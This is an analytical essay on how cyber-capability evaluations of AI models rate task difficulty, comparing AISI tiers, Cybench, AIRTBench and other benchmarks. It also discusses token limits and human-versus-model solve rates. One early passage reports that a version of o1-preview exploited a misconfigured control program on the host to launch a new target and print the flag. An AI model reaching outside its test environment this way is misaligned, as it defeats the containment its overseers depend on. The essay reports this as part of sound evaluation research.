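| Dated definitions that name the reference population | Whether an apprentice has six months' experience or two years' | No |
| Each task's separate ratings and the rule for combining them | Whether a tier reflects the hardest step or the sum of the steps | No, if the tasks have only numbers |
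| Instructions, hints, tools and access to code | Whether two testers set equally hard versions of a task | Partly |
| The number of tasks in each tier and a record of changes | Why a model's score changed from 73% to 68.6% | No |
| Results for each task, with the model version, attempts and limits | How much of a gap comes from the choice of tasks | No, if the tasks have only numbers |
| The rule for unintended solutions | Whether a shortcut counts as a success at the task's tier | No |
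| The tester's own ratings of some public tasks | How its scale lines up with other testers' scales | No |

Whether a tester counts unintended solutions can change a score considerably. In September 2024, OpenAI said that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. One task was supposed to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. A tester who counted only intended solutions would have reported much less than 7.3% for o1-preview on professional tasks.

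In another case, the target machine for one task had failed to start because of a fault in the test system. A version of o1-preview without the final safety training found a misconfigured control program on the host computer, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had that copy print the flag. This required different skills from those the task was supposed to test.

Testers have two good reasons to keep some information secret. The first is contamination. If a model has seen a task's solution in training, its score no longer shows whether it could have solved the task on its own. US AISI and UK AISI give this as a reason for the 32 private tasks in the British part of the o1 test. The second reason is misuse. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because a realistic exercise, such as writing malware, could also teach an attacker.

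These reasons justify hiding the tasks, the solutions and most of the instructions, but not how many tasks a tier has, how the tester combined its ratings or whether the set has changed. Testers could publish a table of results for "task 1" to "task 21" without giving a model anything to memorise or an attacker anything to copy. In the o1 report, the US institute published every model's success rate on all 40 *Cybench* tasks, and readers needed those figures to work out how much o1's score depends on the choice of tasks.

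The best way to link the scales would be for testers to rate the same public tasks. AISI and OpenAI's in-house expert could each assign their own tiers to the 40 *Cybench* tasks. If AISI called most of them apprentice tasks and OpenAI called most of them collegiate, readers would have a rough conversion between the two scales without either tester revealing a private task. At two hours per task, this would take each expert 80 hours, or about $11,500 at METR's rate for a software engineer. The raters would need to agree on the instructions and tools first, and ideally they wouldn't look at the published solve times.

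Running the same model on both sets is a poorer way to compare them, because the result also depends on each tester's agent. Going by GPT-4o's results, a model that can solve more than a quarter of *Cybench* would seem unable to solve OpenAI's professional tasks, but going by o1-preview's, those tasks would seem only about twice as hard as *Cybench*.

Irregular may already be able to compare AISI's tiers with its own privately. The Decoder reports that Irregular helped build AISI's advanced tasks, and Irregular sorts its own tasks into five levels based on SOLVE scores. If it scored the AISI tasks the same way, it could publish a small table showing how many tasks from each AISI tier fall into each of its levels. Readers could then see whether AISI's "expert" is closer to SOLVE's "hard".

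## How well does a human difficulty label predict what a model can solve?

Even if testers agreed on their tiers, the tiers would still describe how hard tasks are for people. AISI calls human times "inexact predictors" of how models perform, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. A model that solves "expert-level" tasks may therefore fail some lower-tier ones, though many readers assume it can do nearly all of them, as a human expert could.

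### Success usually falls from tier to tier

AISI's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview mostly fit the assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the scores for all four tiers:

| AISI tier | Token limit per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 2.5 million | About 95% |
| Apprentice | 2.5 million | About 85% |
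| Practitioner | 50 million | About 93% |
| Expert | 50 million | 73% |

Under each token limit, the model did worse on the higher tier. GPT-5.5 later showed a larger drop, from 99% on practitioner tasks to 71.4% on expert ones, according to The Decoder.

The 12 models in *AIRTBench*, the benchmark about attacking AI systems, show the same order, succeeding on average in 31.7% of attempts at easy tasks, 10.7% at medium ones and 1.8% at hard ones. Only Llama 4 17B did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, and the percentages suggest that it had one success in each tier.

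*AIRTBench* also gives human results for 27 of its 70 tasks. Across these tasks, the share of people who solved a task correlates at about 0.81 with the number of models that solved it at least once. Human solving times predict this number less well, with a correlation of −0.61 between the logarithm of the time and the number of models. Some average times exceed 2,000 hours, so they must include long periods when nobody was working on the task.

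Human solve time can be a good predictor of whether a model will solve a task. On *Cybench*, o1 solved all 11 tasks that took human teams up to 11 minutes, but only 2 of the 19 that took more than an hour.

### A token limit can hide or create the pattern

Mythos Preview did better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, although practitioner tasks are supposed to be harder. The most likely reason is that AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens on the practitioner tasks. The tasks may also differ in other ways, since AISI built its advanced tasks with two outside companies, Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. Running the apprentice tasks with 50 million tokens would show how much of the difference comes from the token limit.

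A low token limit can also make a tier look harder than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on *AIRTBench*'s hard tasks, 14%. This probably means 14 successes in 100 attempts, which matches its eight successes on "cubic", five on "miner" and one on "turtle". The model used about 64,000 tokens on cubic and 67,000 on miner, but only 1,600 on a simpler task, "puppeteer1". With a limit of 30,000 tokens, it would probably have lost nearly all its successes on hard tasks and none on puppeteer1.

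AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons, partly because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate one. For these models, some of the apparent effect of task length therefore comes from the limit.

### A task that 11 of 12 agents solved

The clearest exceptions come from a university contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026). Human teams had 24 hours to solve 17 tasks. Twelve AI set-ups, each pairing one of four agents with one of three Claude models, attempted the same tasks. The tasks were new, so the models couldn't have learned the solutions in training.

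On a task labelled O3, 44% of human teams and 11 of the 12 agent set-ups (92%) succeeded. On C1, a cryptography task, 63% of human teams succeeded but only 4 of the 12 set-ups (33%) did. Tang and colleagues conclude that tasks that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for agents. They found that agents did best on tasks that mainly required writing and running code, and struggled with tasks that required many tools or a long series of interactions.

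These two tasks are real exceptions, but the human results still predict most of the agents' results. The correlation between the two solve rates is 0.84 across all 17 tasks, and 0.79 without the three tasks that no human team or agent solved. A straight line fitted to the 17 tasks predicts that 53% of the set-ups would solve O3 and 73% would solve C1, missing each by about 39 percentage points.

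The paper's figures for whole categories make the exceptions look larger. It adds up the gaps on five miscellaneous tasks to report that agents beat people by 55.62 percentage points in that category. The average gap is 11 points, and most of it comes from O3.

The study's design could have raised or lowered the correlation. The researchers gave 41 of the 95 contestants an AI assistant, which may have brought the human solve rates closer to the agents' rates. The 12 set-ups also share three models, so they are far from 12 independent tests.

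Some agents failed because of their tools. One reverse-engineering task came with a program that opens a window, but the agent's computer had no display, and the agent used up its budget trying to run the program. It solved the task after a person told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. The agent originally failed mainly because it lacked the display and the file, both of which a human contestant with an ordinary laptop would have had.

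The contest's own difficulty tiers predicted the agents' success less well than the solve rates did. Across all 12 set-ups combined, the success rate was 43% on the nine easy tasks and 22% on the six medium ones. On the two hard tasks, it was either 21% or 25%, because the paper's counts for one set-up are inconsistent. Two hard tasks are too few to show whether the hard tier was any harder for the agents than the medium tier.

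### Was "turtle" easier for models?

Only 4 of the 69 people who tried the turtle task solved it (6%), but three models also solved it. *AIRTBench* calls all three frontier models, although one is Llama 4 17B, a freely downloadable model that solved only six other tasks.

Each of the three models solved turtle in only one of its ten attempts. Across all 12 models, fewer than 3% of about 115 attempts succeeded, so by that measure turtle was hard for models too. Llama's successful attempt took 0.3 minutes, so it may have been a lucky guess. No model solved "brig1" or "brig2", the other two tasks with human solve rates of 6% or less.

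Other tasks in the set are better exceptions. Between 22% and 38% of people solved "extractor2", "librarian" and "popcorn", but no model did. Three models solved "fragile", which only 9% of people solved. These are only four of the 27 tasks, and people chose which tasks to try, so each human percentage comes from a different group.

### Is an agent's speed advantage uneven?

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, compared their AI agent's solving times with those of the fastest human on 54 exercises from Hack The Box and other sources. The agent's advantage seems to have almost nothing to do with the difficulty label:

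| Level | Agent's speed compared with the fastest human |
|---|---|
| Very easy | 799 times as fast |
| Easy | 0.98 times as fast |
| Medium | 11 times as fast |
| Hard | 0.91 times as fast |
| Insane | 0.65 times as fast |

These figures are total human time divided by total agent time, so a few slow human records can dominate them. Three very easy tasks account for 96% of the human time at that level. The first human solve of one of them, SpookyPass, took almost five days, while the agent needed 19 seconds. Hack The Box considers the task very easy, so hardly anyone can have been trying to solve it for most of that time. Without the five very easy tasks whose first solves took more than three hours, the agent's advantage falls from 799 times to less than 3 times.

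The agent's advantage on medium tasks has a similar cause. Most of it comes from robotics exercises that took humans 84 hours in total, and without those exercises the agent would be only about twice as fast as humans.

The 11 full machines from Hack The Box give a fairer comparison because, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out, people compete much harder to solve these first. The agent was 0.40 times as fast as people on the five machines rated easy, 0.52 times on the three rated medium, 0.74 times on the two rated hard and 0.65 times on the one rated insane. On these machines, the agent mostly came closer to human times as the difficulty rating rose, although the researchers conclude that it falls further behind as tasks get harder.

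The labels roughly predicted how long the agent took, which averaged 81 minutes on easy machines, 100 on medium ones, 315 on hard ones and 287 on the one insane machine. A ratio of human to agent speed can't show this, because it would be the same at every level if hard tasks took both people and the agent ten times as long as easy ones. The study is less informative about whether the agent could solve tasks at each level, because the researchers picked the best combination of model and agent design for most exercises and sometimes helped the agent.

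### When models solve nearly everything

Tiers become less useful when models reach the top of the scale. In the Rasch model, which estimates ability from solved and unsolved tasks, the information that one attempt at a task gives about a model's ability is

I = P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of solving it. The information is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.01 when P is 99%. It takes about 25 tasks of the second kind to reveal as much as one of the first. GPT-5.5's 99% on practitioner tasks therefore leaves AISI's expert tier to do most of the work of separating the best models.

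With so few informative tasks left, one labelling error can decide a comparison. Suppose an expert tier has 21 tasks. Models A and B both solve the same 19, A also solves a twentieth, and neither solves the last. A scores 95% and B scores 90%. If the raters had put the twentieth task in the practitioner tier, both models would score 95% on expert tasks. If they had moved the unsolved task instead, A would score 100%. The hardest tasks also have the least human data behind their labels, as with AISI's six longest tasks.

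People almost never completed the harder challenges in RAND's trial, but Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code could solve every challenge for less than $20 in total. Because its success rate was 100%, the results can't show whether the challenges that were harder for people were also harder for the model. Finding out would take a weaker model or a smaller budget.

### From tiers to ranges and real systems

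In its April post on Mythos Preview, AISI predicted that tests without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues also recommend adding defenders, but warn that such tests cost more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. A difficulty label for such a test would have to describe the defenders as well as the task.

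AISI was still publishing results by tier in spring 2026, when it tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its more recent reports emphasise other measures. In July, its main result for freely downloadable models was how many months they lagged behind the best closed ones. In December, it reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

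AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The completion rate therefore separates the older model from the newer two, but it can't show which of the newer two is better. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so the range was somewhat easier than AISI had intended.

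Testers can also misjudge how long a test will stay hard for models. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

Irregular still uses difficulty bands but has changed what they describe. Its 2026 benchmark, *FrontierCyber*, gives models real phones, routers, databases and other software to attack. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. In one challenge, the model controls a phone app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder, with a hidden flag used to confirm success.

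Because nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how readable the code is, how closely researchers have already examined it, what access the model starts with and how strong the system's defences are. It uses the prediction to rate each challenge easy, medium, hard or elite.

After the run, Irregular compares the prediction with what the models did, including partial progress. To detect such progress, for instance, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the output of a model that should have access only to the phone's browser, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the flag.

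This method can cover unknown flaws, which Irregular's earlier SOLVE score excludes. But models now influence the difficulty estimates that Irregular uses to judge them. A challenge that every model fails may be extremely difficult or may have no solution. Adjusting the bands on one group of models and testing another would make the comparison less circular.

The bands can also go out of date. An elite challenge may become routine once someone publishes the technique it requires, or impossible once the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Irregular therefore advises against comparing one model's June result with another's September result, even on the same version of the benchmark. AISI's private CTF tasks are less realistic but easier to keep unchanged, so they are better suited to tracking progress over several years.

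### Should models have their own difficulty scale?

Testers could avoid the mismatch between people and models by calculating difficulty from models' results alone. They already have thousands of attempts, which cost far less than timing experts. Some evidence also suggests that such a scale would work for more than one model. In *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of how planted traps affect AI agents, the agents captured 136 flags in 330 ordinary attempts. GPT-5 did best, and roughly the same tasks were easy and hard for the other models.

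Different models don't always solve the same tasks, though. In *AIRTBench*, only Gemini 2.5 Pro solved "extractor" and only DeepSeek R1 solved "probe", each in one of ten attempts. A difficulty scale based on model results also depends on the agents' tools, as the missing display in Tang and colleagues' study shows. It would need regular updates as models improve, and it couldn't place a task that every model fails.

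The larger drawback of a model-based scale is that it can't show whose skills a model can replace, which is what governments use tiers to find out. Human labels can help with that even when they predict models' results badly. Fewer than half of the human teams solved O3, so an agent that solves it reliably can do something most of those teams couldn't, even though O3 was easy for the agents.

A person who solves a difficult hacking task usually has many related skills, but a model may not, so its score may not predict what it can do on other tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved miner, which 13% of people solved, in half of its attempts, but it never solved popcorn, which 38% of people solved. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert tasks but failed about 15% of its attempts at apprentice tasks, so its expert score doesn't show that it can do everything an apprentice does.

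Human labels are therefore better for reporting which skills a model can replace, and a model-based scale is better for comparing models. Testers can calculate the model-based scale from attempts they have already made, so they can use both. They could also compare the two to find tasks worth investigating. If models easily solve a task that people find hard, they may have found a shortcut. When a task is hard only for models, the agent may lack a tool that any human player would have.
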